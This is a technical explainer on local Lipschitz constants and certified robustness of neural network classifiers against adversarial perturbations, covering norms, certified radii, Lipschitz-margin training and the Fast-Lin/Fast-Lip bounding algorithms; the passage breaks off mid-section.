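# Local Lipschitz constants as a measure of how stable and how attackable a classifier is, and their use in face recognition networks

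## Classifiers, small perturbations and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Machine learning researchers became interested in it because neural networks can be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. A network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after an alteration too slight for a viewer to notice. A Lipschitz constant limits how much such an alteration can change the network's output. A constant that holds for every input often gives only a weak limit, but a local constant has to hold only near one input and can be much smaller. Small alterations can also mislead face recognition systems, which compare two images instead of choosing among fixed classes.

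### Scores, layers and adversarial examples

In this literature, a classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K scores, or logits, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For example, a classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, takes 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values and returns ten scores.

A ReLU network computes its scores by alternating two operations. It multiplies the current vector by a matrix of trained weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. Then it applies the activation function relu(u) = max(0, u) to each entry, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. With three matrices the whole network is

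f(x) = W₃ relu(W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Each entry that passes through a ReLU is a neuron, which is on when the incoming value is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network computes only matrix products and additions. It is therefore piecewise linear, and its slopes change only where a neuron switches on or off.

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that alters the classifier's decision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an input x, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used an approximate numerical search. It found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on networks for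 MNIST, ImageNet and YouTube images.

Their comparison with random noise shows why a worst-case measure is needed. One MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons made no errors on its training images. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale) reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and a random direction is almost never harmful. Testing a network with noise therefore reveals little about what an attacker could do.

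### Norms and dual norms

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any entry, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in l∞, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) reports that, for images, attackers and defenders most often use l∞ as a rough stand-in for what people can perceive.

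Every norm has a dual norm, which measures slopes. Suppose that a score depends linearly on two pixels, rising by 3 for each unit of the first and falling by 4 for each unit of the second. Its gradient is (3, −4). The dual norm of this gradient is the most that a perturbation of size 1, measured in the original norm, can change the score.

- In l2 the best direction is along the gradient itself, and the change is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
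- In l∞ the attacker may move both pixels by a full unit, each in the harmful direction, and the change is 3 + 4 = 7.
- In l1 the attacker does best to spend everything on the steeper pixel, and the change is 4.

The answers are the l2, l1 and l∞ norms of the gradient, respectively. So the l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l∞ norms are dual to each other. In general, the lp and lq norms are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

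### Why the constant equals the largest slope

In symbols, L is a Lipschitz constant of f on a region if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

The constant is global if the region contains all inputs and local if the region is a ball, meaning all points within a stated distance of one input. Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, so "the exact constant" means the smallest valid L.

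The sigmoid function of one variable, s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), shows how the Lipschitz constant relates to the slope. Its graph is steepest at u = 0, where the slope is 1/4. By the mean value theorem, the average slope between any two points equals the slope at some point between them, so it cannot exceed 1/4. It approaches 1/4 as both points approach zero. The exact global constant is therefore 1/4, the largest slope. Some published work gives it as 1, an error that the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects. The value 1 is still a valid Lipschitz constant, but it is four times larger than necessary.

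Within the ball of radius 1 around u = 4, the same function is steepest at u = 3. Its slope there is about 0.045, so its local constant is less than a fifth of the global constant. The ReLU function has a global constant of 1, but its local constant around −2 with radius 1 is 0 because the function is flat there. With radius 3, the ball extends past the kink at zero and the local constant is 1. A local constant therefore depends on the radius and never decreases as the radius grows.

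Definitions of the local constant differ slightly. The one above compares any two points in the ball, as does *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026). *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compares each point only with the centre, which gives 1/3 rather than 1 for the ReLU around −2 with radius 3. Both versions limit how far the output can move from its value at the centre, but only the two-point version matches the largest slope. From here on, "local Lipschitz constant" means the two-point version.

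For a function h with many inputs and one output, the dual norm of the gradient takes the place of the slope. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state it as follows. On a convex, closed and bounded region S, such as a ball,

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ₚ, where L is the maximum over S of ‖∇h‖_q and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

As before, the straight line from x to y stays inside S because S is convex. At some point on the line, the slope along it equals the average slope between x and y, and the size of this slope is at most the dual norm of the gradient at that point. When the function has several outputs, as a classifier does, the Jacobian replaces the gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

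ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists. Weng and colleagues handle these with one-sided derivatives, and the result still holds. For a ReLU network, the exact local constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the linear patches that overlap the ball. The number of patches makes this hard to compute, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) point out in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that computing the exact constant in l2 is NP-hard even for a network with a single output, so no known method does it in reasonable time for all networks.

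Sampling pairs of points in the ball gives only a lower bound on the exact local constant. The constant is at least as large as the ratio of output change to input change for any pair, but an untested pair may have a larger ratio. Asante and colleagues use such a ratio, between an image and an altered copy with the same label, to pick training images for adversarial treatment. They prove that it never exceeds the local constant if the copy lies inside the ball. The ratio is good enough for ranking images, but it cannot provide a guarantee, which requires an upper bound.

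### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues had already computed a simple upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant in 2013, in their analysis of its "unstability". They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplied the bounds together. If the first layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂.

The constant of each layer is easy to bound. Multiplication by a matrix W stretches l2 distances by at most W's largest singular value, called its operator norm or spectral norm. Adding the bias doesn't change the distance between two points, because it shifts both equally. ReLU never increases that distance, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A convolutional layer is also a matrix multiplication, though a very large one, and Szegedy and colleagues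 derived its norm from the Fourier transform of its filters. If all of a network's activations have constant 1, the product of its layers' spectral norms is a global Lipschitz constant. Some modern activations have a larger constant. Luo and colleagues, in their survey, give about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

For AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet classifier, the method gave bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000, not counting the network's contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own constants. Under this bound, an l2 change of 0.001 in the image could move the vector of scores by almost 800.

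Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", whereas small ones guarantee that there are none. If L times the size of the perturbation is too small to close the gap between the two highest scores, no perturbation of that size can change the decision. A large bound may be harmless for two reasons. First, multiplying the layers' bounds assumes that the direction one layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not happen. Second, even when the exact constant is large, the scores may all rise together, or the winning score may be the one that rises. Szegedy and colleagues also suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, though their aim was to improve accuracy on new data.

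Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. One example is the standard self-attention layer of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Luo and colleagues explain that the layer's sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so it has only local constants.

### Score margin and input margin

The score margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The input margin, which Weng and colleagues call the minimum adversarial distortion, is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "margin" for these two quantities and for a third, the distance to the decision boundary inside a hidden layer.

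The score margin and the input margin are different quantities. For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and two classes, and the first score exceeds the second by 2x. At x = 0.5 the score margin is 1, and the input margin is 0.5 because the decision changes at x = 0. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the score margin to 10 and makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but every decision stays the same and the input margin is still 0.5. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a large score in a recurrent network need not mean a large distance to the boundary, and uses the Jacobian to link the two. Dividing the score margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the input margin.

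Asante and colleagues prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large score margin at an input, and an arbitrarily small training loss, while its local Lipschitz constant there exceeds any chosen value. The proof constructs a function for this purpose, so it does not show how often trained networks behave this way. It does show that a confident prediction does not imply a small local constant.

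The score margin takes one run of the network to compute. The input margin is much harder to find, so in practice one looks for lower and upper bounds. A certified radius gives a lower bound, and any successful attack gives an upper bound, since the nearest differently labelled input can be no farther away than the one the attacker found.

### Stability and attackability

A network is stable around an input if small changes to that input cause only small changes in the output. The local Lipschitz constant measures this stability directly, and a smaller constant means that the network is more stable around that input.

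Attackability concerns the classifier's decision and has no single agreed definition. Raina and Gales measure it by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In their experiments on small colour photographs, they call an image attackable if this size is below 0.05, robust if it is above 0.39, and neither if it is in between. They estimate the size with a simple one-step attack, so their values are upper bounds on the input margin. They also found that a detector trained to recognise attackable images did better than the network's confidence, and concluded that confidence is a poor proxy for distance to the boundary.

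Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, uses the reciprocal of the smallest perturbation, so a higher number means the target is easier to attack. The perturbation acts on an intermediate layer whose entries stand for human-readable concepts, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and the numbers do not apply to perturbations of pixels. Sridhar reports that a training method raised the smallest perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200. But the layer has 312 entries between 0 and 1, and two such vectors are at most about 17.7 apart, so no change to a real image could move its vector a distance of 4,200.

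Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, instead fix the size of the perturbation and ask how much harm it can do. For classifiers that assign several labels at once, they measure this harm by how many labels an attacker can flip. Their upper bound on the worst-case training loss is the ordinary loss plus the perturbation size times a constant. This constant is again the product of the layers' norms, or 1 if that product is less than 1. For a single-label classifier, the attacker can either change the label or not, depending on whether the input margin lies within the fixed perturbation size.

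Attackability here means how small a deliberate perturbation of the input can be and still change the decision, so it is high where the input margin is small. It depends on the gap between the two highest scores as well as on stability. A very stable classifier is therefore still easy to attack at an input where these scores are almost equal, and an unstable one can be hard to attack where the gap is large enough.

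## Why the guaranteed margin shrinks as the Lipschitz constant grows

A driver who is 100 km from a town and never exceeds 50 km/h needs at least two hours to get there. The gap between the winning score and a rival's score is like the distance, and the Lipschitz constant is like the speed limit because it bounds how fast the gap can close as the input changes. Dividing the gap by the constant gives the guaranteed margin, called the certified radius, so a larger constant gives a smaller radius.

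### From the score gap to a certified radius

Let y be the class that the network predicts at the input x, and let j be any other class. The lead of y over j is

g_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x).

The lead is positive at x, and class j cannot overtake y while it stays positive. Suppose that L_j is a local Lipschitz constant of g_j on the ball of radius R around x. For every perturbation δ of size at most R, the definition gives

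|g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x)| ≤ L_j ‖δ‖.

In the worst case the whole change goes against y, so

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < g_j(x)/L_j. The prediction stays y if this holds for all rival classes at once, so the rival with the smallest ratio sets the limit. No perturbation smaller than

r = min( R, min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j )

can change the decision, which makes r a certified radius.

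Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved this result for classifiers whose scores have continuous derivatives. Weng and colleagues gave the shorter proof used here and extended it to ReLU networks. They picture the lead as a curve inside a double cone whose tip is at the current lead and whose sides have slopes L_j and −L_j. The decision is safe until the lower side reaches zero. They also give a version for an attacker who wants one particular class j, which uses only the ratio for that class, still capped by R.

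Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1. Within R = 0.5 of the input, the top class's lead over the second has a local Lipschitz constant of 10, and its lead over the third has a constant of 40. The lead over the second class is 2, so that class cannot overtake the top one within a distance of 2/10 = 0.2. The lead over the third class is 4, but it can shrink four times as fast, so that class is ruled out only within 4/40 = 0.1. The third class therefore limits the certified radius to 0.1, even though it has the lowest score. Checking only the top two scores would give a radius of 0.2, twice what the constants support.

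### Why R caps the answer

The constant L_j limits the slope only inside the ball of radius R. If the ratio is larger than R, the argument does not cover the space between the edge of the ball and that larger distance, where the lead may disappear.

For example, suppose that a classifier with a single input has a lead of 1 at x = 0. The lead stays at 1 up to a distance of 1 and then falls by 10 per unit, so the decision changes at a distance of 1.1. With R = 0.5, the lead is flat throughout the ball, so the local constant is 0 and the ratio of the lead to the constant is infinite. Without the cap at R, this would imply that no attack exists at any distance. With the cap, the certified radius is 0.5. With R = 1, it rises to 1, close to the true 1.1. With R = 2, the ball includes the steep part, so the constant is 10 and the certified radius drops to 0.1.

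The certified radius is limited by the ball's radius R when the ball is small and by the local Lipschitz constant L_j when it is large. Hein and Andriushchenko choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. Increasing R can only raise L_j, which lowers the ratio of the margin to L_j or leaves it unchanged, so they can find the best R by binary search.

A global constant needs no cap, but in this example it certifies a margin of only 0.1. Hein and Andriushchenko expected the same problem in good classifiers generally, because an ideal robust classifier has almost constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp zones set the global constant, which reduces the guaranteed margin even for inputs far from those zones.

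One experiment compared global and local Lipschitz constants on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. On MNIST, the certified radius from the global constant was on average between 0.21 and 0.69 of the radius from the local one, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was between 0.13 and 0.24, so using the local constant certified a radius up to about eight times as large.

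Hein and Andriushchenko base their local bound on how far a perturbation can shift the value entering a hidden neuron. A perturbation of l2 size R shifts it by at most R times the l2 norm of that neuron's weights, which gives a highest and a lowest possible slope for each activation function inside the ball. They write the squared gradient of the lead as a sum over pairs of neurons, and in each term they insert whichever of the two slopes makes the sum larger. With more hidden layers, they would have to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation would grow rapidly.

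### Constants for score differences

Hein and Andriushchenko call L_j a local cross-Lipschitz constant, since it belongs to the difference between two scores. One could instead bound each score separately and add the two constants, because

‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖ ≤ ‖∇f_y‖ + ‖∇f_j‖.

Adding the Lipschitz constants of the scores f_y and f_j gives a valid bound on how fast their difference can change, but the bound can be far too large. If f_y rises by 101 per unit of some input and f_j rises by 100, the constants add up to 201, yet the difference changes by only 1 per unit because the rise shared by both scores cancels and doesn't affect the decision. The cross-Lipschitz constant, which bounds the difference directly, is therefore 1. If f_y exceeds f_j by 2, the certified radius is 2 with the cross-Lipschitz constant and about 0.01 with the sum.

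Hein and Andriushchenko also used the idea in training by adding a penalty equal to the squared l2 norm of the difference between two scores' gradients, averaged over all pairs of classes and all training images. For neural networks on MNIST, the penalty improved both certified radii and resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10, it did not significantly improve certified radii.

Hein and Andriushchenko also report results for kernel classifiers, which build each score from bell-shaped functions centred on the training images. On MNIST, the average adversarial perturbation they found had size 1.91 with standard regularisation and 3.12 with the new penalty, at nearly the same test error. But the average certified radius fell from 0.058 to 0.045. They attribute the weak guarantees to their bound for kernel classifiers, which limits each term of a long sum separately. When the bound on L_j is this loose,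 a change in the certified radius may come more from the bound than from the classifier.

### One constant for the whole network

Many methods, such as multiplying the layers' spectral norms, give a single Lipschitz constant L for the full vector of scores. Turning L into a certified radius requires knowing how much the top score's lead over the runner-up can shrink when the score vector moves by a given amount.

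Write Δ_y and Δ_j for the changes in the two scores. The lead shrinks by Δ_j − Δ_y. If L is a constant in l2, the squares of all score changes add up to at most (L‖δ‖)². An attacker who wants to close the gap as fast as possible lowers f_y and raises f_j by the same amount t and leaves the other scores alone. Then 2t² = (L‖δ‖)², so t = L‖δ‖/√2, and the lead shrinks by 2t = √2 L‖δ‖. Hence

r = score margin / (√2 L) for l2.

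If L is a constant in l∞, every score may change by the full L‖δ‖. The winner can fall by that amount while the rival rises by it, so the lead shrinks by up to 2L‖δ‖ and

r = score margin / (2L) for l∞.

In l1, the absolute changes in the two scores sum to at most L‖δ‖, so the factor is 1. For each norm, the factor is the dual norm of (1, −1), the gradient of the lead with respect to the two scores. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the general form, 2^((p−1)/p) for lp. If L is only a local constant, these radii must also be capped at R.

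Published versions of the factor differ, sometimes only in notation. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the l2 radius as √2 · margin/(2L), which equals margin/(√2 L). *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) treats a network with constant K as safe from l∞ perturbations smaller than ε if the score margin exceeds Kε/2. This is a real discrepancy, because it gives a radius of 2 · margin/K, four times what the derivation allows.

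A classifier with one input x and scores x and −x shows that the printed condition is wrong. Neither score changes by more than the input does, so K = 1. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 1. The decision changes at x = 0, a distance of 0.5 away, which equals margin/(2K). Under the printed condition, the decision could not change within a distance of 2. The same three researchers also co-authored the paper by Li and colleagues, which has the correct factor.

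In the example with scores 5, 3 and 1, suppose the whole network has an l2 constant of 30. The certified radius is then 2/(√2 × 30) ≈ 0.047, less than half of the 0.1 that the pairwise constants gave. It is smaller because the whole-network formula divides the smallest lead, which is over the second-ranked class, by a bound on how fast any lead can shrink, and the lead over the third-ranked class can shrink fastest. A better estimate of L would hardly help. If 40 is the exact constant for the third-ranked class, L is at least 40/√2 ≈ 28.3, so the formula cannot certify a radius above 0.05.

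Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the l2 formula and called the protected ball a "guarded area". They also used a compromise between one constant for all pairs of classes and a separately calculated constant for each pair. The last layer of most classifiers computes the score for class j as a sum of the previous layer's outputs, weighted by a vector w_j. If the earlier layers together have constant L_sub, the lead of y over j has a constant of at most L_sub ‖w_y − w_j‖₂. This takes one long calculation for the whole network and one quick subtraction per pair of classes. The result is never worse than multiplying L_sub by the last layer's spectral norm and using the √2 formula, because ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is at most √2 times that norm.

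### Where the relation is exact

For a linear classifier with scores f_j(x) = w_j · x + b_j, the lead f_y − f_j has the same gradient everywhere. Its exact Lipschitz constant in the lp norm is therefore ‖w_y − w_j‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and R can be arbitrarily large. The certified radius then equals the input margin, because an attacker who moves in the worst direction reduces the lead at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary.

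Suppose the lead is 10 and has the gradient (3, −4) from the earlier example, so its constant is 5 in l2, 7 in l∞ and 4 in l1. Dividing the lead by these constants gives certified radii of 2, about 1.43 and 2.5. In l2, the perturbation (−1.2, 1.6) has size 2 and lowers the lead by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, so the two scores become equal. Doubling the constant while keeping the lead the same halves the true input margin here. However, the nearest point on the boundary may have pixel values below 0 or above 1. An attacker who needs a valid image may therefore have to use a larger perturbation, and Hein and Andriushchenko give a fast algorithm for that case.

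For other classifiers, the inverse relation applies to the guaranteed margin, and the actual input margin can be much larger. If the lead is 1 + 0.1 sin(1000x), its slope reaches 100, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 1/100 = 0.01. But no perturbation of any size changes the decision, because the slope always reverses before the lead falls below 0.9. In a network with many inputs, the steepest slope may also occur in a part of the ball, or in a direction, that doesn't lead towards the decision boundary.

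Conversely, a small input margin does imply a large Lipschitz constant relative to the lead. If an attacker finds an input labelled j at distance D from x, the lead g_j has fallen from g_j(x) to zero or below over that distance, so L_j must be at least g_j(x)/D on any ball around x that contains that input.

Replacing L_j with the slope at x takes less computation. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) uses the resulting quantity, the gradient-normalised margin, which approximates the distance to the boundary by treating the lead as linear and so doesn't guarantee a minimum distance. In the earlier example, where the lead is flat up to a distance of 1, the slope at x is 0. The paper adds 10⁻⁶ to the slope to avoid dividing by zero, which would put the boundary a million units away instead of 1.1. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues samples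 slopes at many points in the ball, but it is also only an estimate.

### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling all scores, as in the earlier example where they were multiplied by ten, changes the Lipschitz constant but no decision. The certified radius doesn't change either, because the score margins and Lipschitz constants change by the same factor. A Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't measure attackability unless the score margin is also given. Any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can be rescaled to have a constant of 1. Anil and colleagues use this when they design networks with constant 1, and they note that scaling the output by K then gives a constant of K.

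A second weakness of whole-network constants is that adding the same function to every score can change L a great deal without changing any lead or decision. In the three-class example, adding 100 times the first pixel to all three scores leaves the pairwise constants at 10 and 40 but raises the whole-network constant from 30 to at least 143, because the added term alone has an l2 constant of 100√3 ≈ 173 and the original scores can cancel at most 30 of it. The √2 formula then certifies less than 0.01, although the classifier is exactly as hard to attack as before.

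Larger weights don't necessarily make a network less robust, even when they raise its Lipschitz constant. Abduweili and Liu infer that they do from a formula for the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights. The constant grows as αᴹ, where α sets the spread of the weights and M is the number of layers. But in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by α also multiplies every score by αᴹ. The top score's lead over the others then grows as fast as the constant, so the certified radius doesn't change. A larger constant would mean less robustness only if the lead grew more slowly than the constant, and the formula doesn't cover the lead.

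### Training for a larger certified radius

Tsuzuku and colleagues built the ratio into training with a method called Lipschitz-margin training. The user chooses a radius c to certify. At each step, the method estimates the network's constant L and adds √2cL to every score except that of the correct class before calculating the loss. If the correct class still has the highest score, its lead before the addition was more than √2cL, so the certified radius is more than c. Scaling up the scores doesn't help the network, because L and the added amount grow with them. If c is extremely large, the best the network can do is return the same scores for every input, which makes it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

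In a small convolutional network for 28 × 28 pixel images, the median certified radius in l2 was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after Lipschitz-margin training. The median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network had size 0.97. So for a typical image, the network trained with Lipschitz-margin training was provably robust to larger perturbations than those that fooled the ordinary network.

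The guarantee is weaker when expressed in l∞. An l2 radius of 1.02 covers all perturbations that change each of the 784 pixels by at most 1.02/28 ≈ 0.036. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that a method by Kolter and Wong, which needs much more computation, had certified an l∞ radius of 0.1 for over 94% of images on the same architecture.

They also measured what weakens the guarantee. For the ordinary network, replacing the computed bound on L with an estimate of the true global constant increased the certified radius by a factor of 39.9. Moving from the global to the local constant added a factor of only 1.13, and the DeepFool attack found perturbations 1.82 times larger than the resulting radius. After Lipschitz-margin training, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. Most of the loss in the ordinary network thus came from multiplying the layers' bounds, and little came from dividing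 the lead by the constant.

The estimates of the true constants came from the largest gradients a search found, so they may be too low, which would make 39.9 too high. The small gain from the local constant doesn't contradict the factor of eight that Hein and Andriushchenko found, because they compared two computed bounds, while Tsuzuku and colleagues compared estimates of the constants themselves.

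In a larger experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They compared their method, Lipschitz-margin training, with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with two methods that restrain the layers' norms without using the score margin. Under an attack with perturbations of l2 size 0.5, accuracy was 18% and 20% with the two norm-based methods, no better than the 21% with weight decay. It was 55% with Lipschitz-margin training, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 98% to 96%. The attack ran for 100 steps from a single starting point, so a stronger one might have lowered all four accuracies under attack.

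Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the difference, both related to scale. Their method enlarges the leads as well as limiting the constant, and it accounts for batch normalisation, a layer that divides values by their typical spread. Halving the weights before such a layer also halves the spread, so the division restores the old scale and limiting the weights alone achieves little. The proven radii on this network were still small, with a median above 0.029. A modified version with a median above 0.08 had only 86% accuracy.

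### How small the constant can be

A classifier cannot have both large leads and an arbitrarily small constant, because it has to tell the classes apart. With two classes, let s(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x) be the signed score, which is positive where the classifier chooses class 1 and negative where it chooses class 2. Suppose that two points lie a distance D apart, that s is at least m at the first and that it is at most −m at the second. The signed score falls by at least 2m between them, so any Lipschitz constant of s on a region containing both points satisfies

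L ≥ 2m / D.

If two points with different labels are 0.5 apart and m = 1, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 4. A constant of exactly 4 certifies a radius of 1/4 around each point when the score there is 1 in size, so the two certified balls meet halfway. A smaller constant would make them overlap, which is impossible because points in the overlap would belong to both classes. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the scores of the two points' classes. Whatever the training method, a classifier that labels both points correctly can certify a radius r around each only if the distance D between them is at least 2r.

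One pair of unusually close points can dominate this bound. A version for whole classes replaces D with the Wasserstein distance W between two distributions P and Q, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move the probability in P to turn it into Q. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, W is also the largest difference in mean value that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have between P and Q. If s has constant L, then s/L has constant 1, and so

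mean of s over P − mean of s over Q ≤ L W.

If the mean signed score is at least m on class 1 and at most −m on class 2, then L ≥ 2m/W. When each class is a single point, W equals D, which gives the earlier bound.

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) describes the smoothness of a classifier as inversely related to the distance between the classes. A step in one of its proofs shows that the smallest Lipschitz constant with which a function can achieve a mean difference of W is 1. Rescaling shows that the smallest constant for a mean difference of 2m is 2m/W, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

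In one of their test cases, class 1 is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and class 2 evenly between 0 and 1, which gives W = 0.5. Mean scores of 1 and −1 then need a constant of at least 4, and the straight line s(x) = 1 − 4x achieves it. The classes overlap between 0 and 0.5, so no classifier can label every example correctly, but the bound still holds because it concerns only averages. For the same reason, it implies that s must be steep somewhere but doesn't give the local constant at any particular input. W is also hard to estimate from examples when the inputs are images, because images have many dimensions. In simulations by Sriperumbudur and colleagues, the estimate was strongly biased for high-dimensional data and needed more samples.

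The same relation holds inside a network. Chuang and colleagues split a classifier into an encoder that turns the input into a vector of features and a predictor that computes scores from them. They bound the error on new data by three terms. The first is the share of training examples whose score margin is at most a chosen value γ. The second is the Lipschitz constant of the score margin, divided by γ and multiplied by the average Wasserstein distance between two random samples of the same class. The third depends only on the number of examples and the required confidence. The constant is again divided by the margin, so rescaling the scores and γ together doesn't change the bound. Chuang and colleagues conclude that a classifier generalises well if the features of each class form a tight cluster and the clusters of different classes lie far apart in Wasserstein distance.

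The predictor can also achieve large leads with a smaller constant when the clusters are farther apart. If the features of two classes are W_f apart, the predictor's constant must be at least 2m/W_f. However, the encoder has to create that separation. An encoder with constant L_e can increase Wasserstein distances by at most a factor of L_e, so W_f ≤ L_e W, where W is the distance between the two classes in the input. The product of the two constants is therefore still at least 2m/W, so lowering the predictor's constant raises the minimum constant the encoder needs.

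## Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip: bounding a ReLU network layer by layer

Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound works for networks with one hidden layer and would become too slow with more. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two faster algorithms for deeper ReLU networks. Both compute certified radii, but in different ways. Four of the researchers had also worked on the CLEVER score, which only estimates a radius.

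Fast-Lin computes a lower bound on the top class's lead over a rival within a ball around the input. If this bound is positive, no perturbation within the ball can make the rival win. Fast-Lip bounds the gradient of the lead, which gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and then divides the lead by that upper bound. Only Fast-Lip bounds the local Lipschitz constant, but its first step uses part of Fast-Lin.

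*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reports that "FastLin" took 2.4 seconds to compute a local Lipschitz constant for a ten-layer network. This is almost certainly a mistake for Fast-Lip, because Fast-Lin does not compute local Lipschitz constants and the paper's other comparisons are with Fast-Lip.

Neither algorithm is exact, which is expected of fast methods. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the l1 input margin of a ReLU network to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. The network in the proof has one input per set, and raising an input from 0 to 1 corresponds to choosing that set. The decision changes only when the chosen sets cover everything,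 so finding the smallest l1 perturbation means finding the smallest cover. The theorem is about the worst case, and the margin may be easier to approximate for trained networks.

### Pre-activation bounds and uncertain neurons

Both algorithms start by finding pre-activation bounds. These are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value z that enters each neuron's ReLU, valid for every input in the ball. They sort the neurons into three groups:

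- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and its output equals z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off, and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is uncertain, because it may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

The first two groups behave linearly throughout the ball, so only uncertain neurons make the problem hard.

In the first layer, the limits are exact and easy to compute. As in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, a perturbation of size ε shifts z by at most ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the neuron's weights w.

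A network with two inputs and two neurons shows how the rest works. Let the lead of one class over the other be

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.5), the two neurons receive 1.5 and 0.5, so the lead is 1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.5 (an l∞ ball of radius 0.5), each pre-activation can move by up to 0.5 × 2 = 1, because the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to 2. The first neuron's pre-activation stays between 0.5 and 2.5, so it is always on. The second neuron's pre-activation stays between −0.5 and 1.5, so it is uncertain.

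While both inputs are positive, f equals the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, so it reaches zero only when x₂ does. The nearest such point is (1, 0), so the true input margin is 0.5.

### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines

Fast-Lin encloses each uncertain ReLU between two lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

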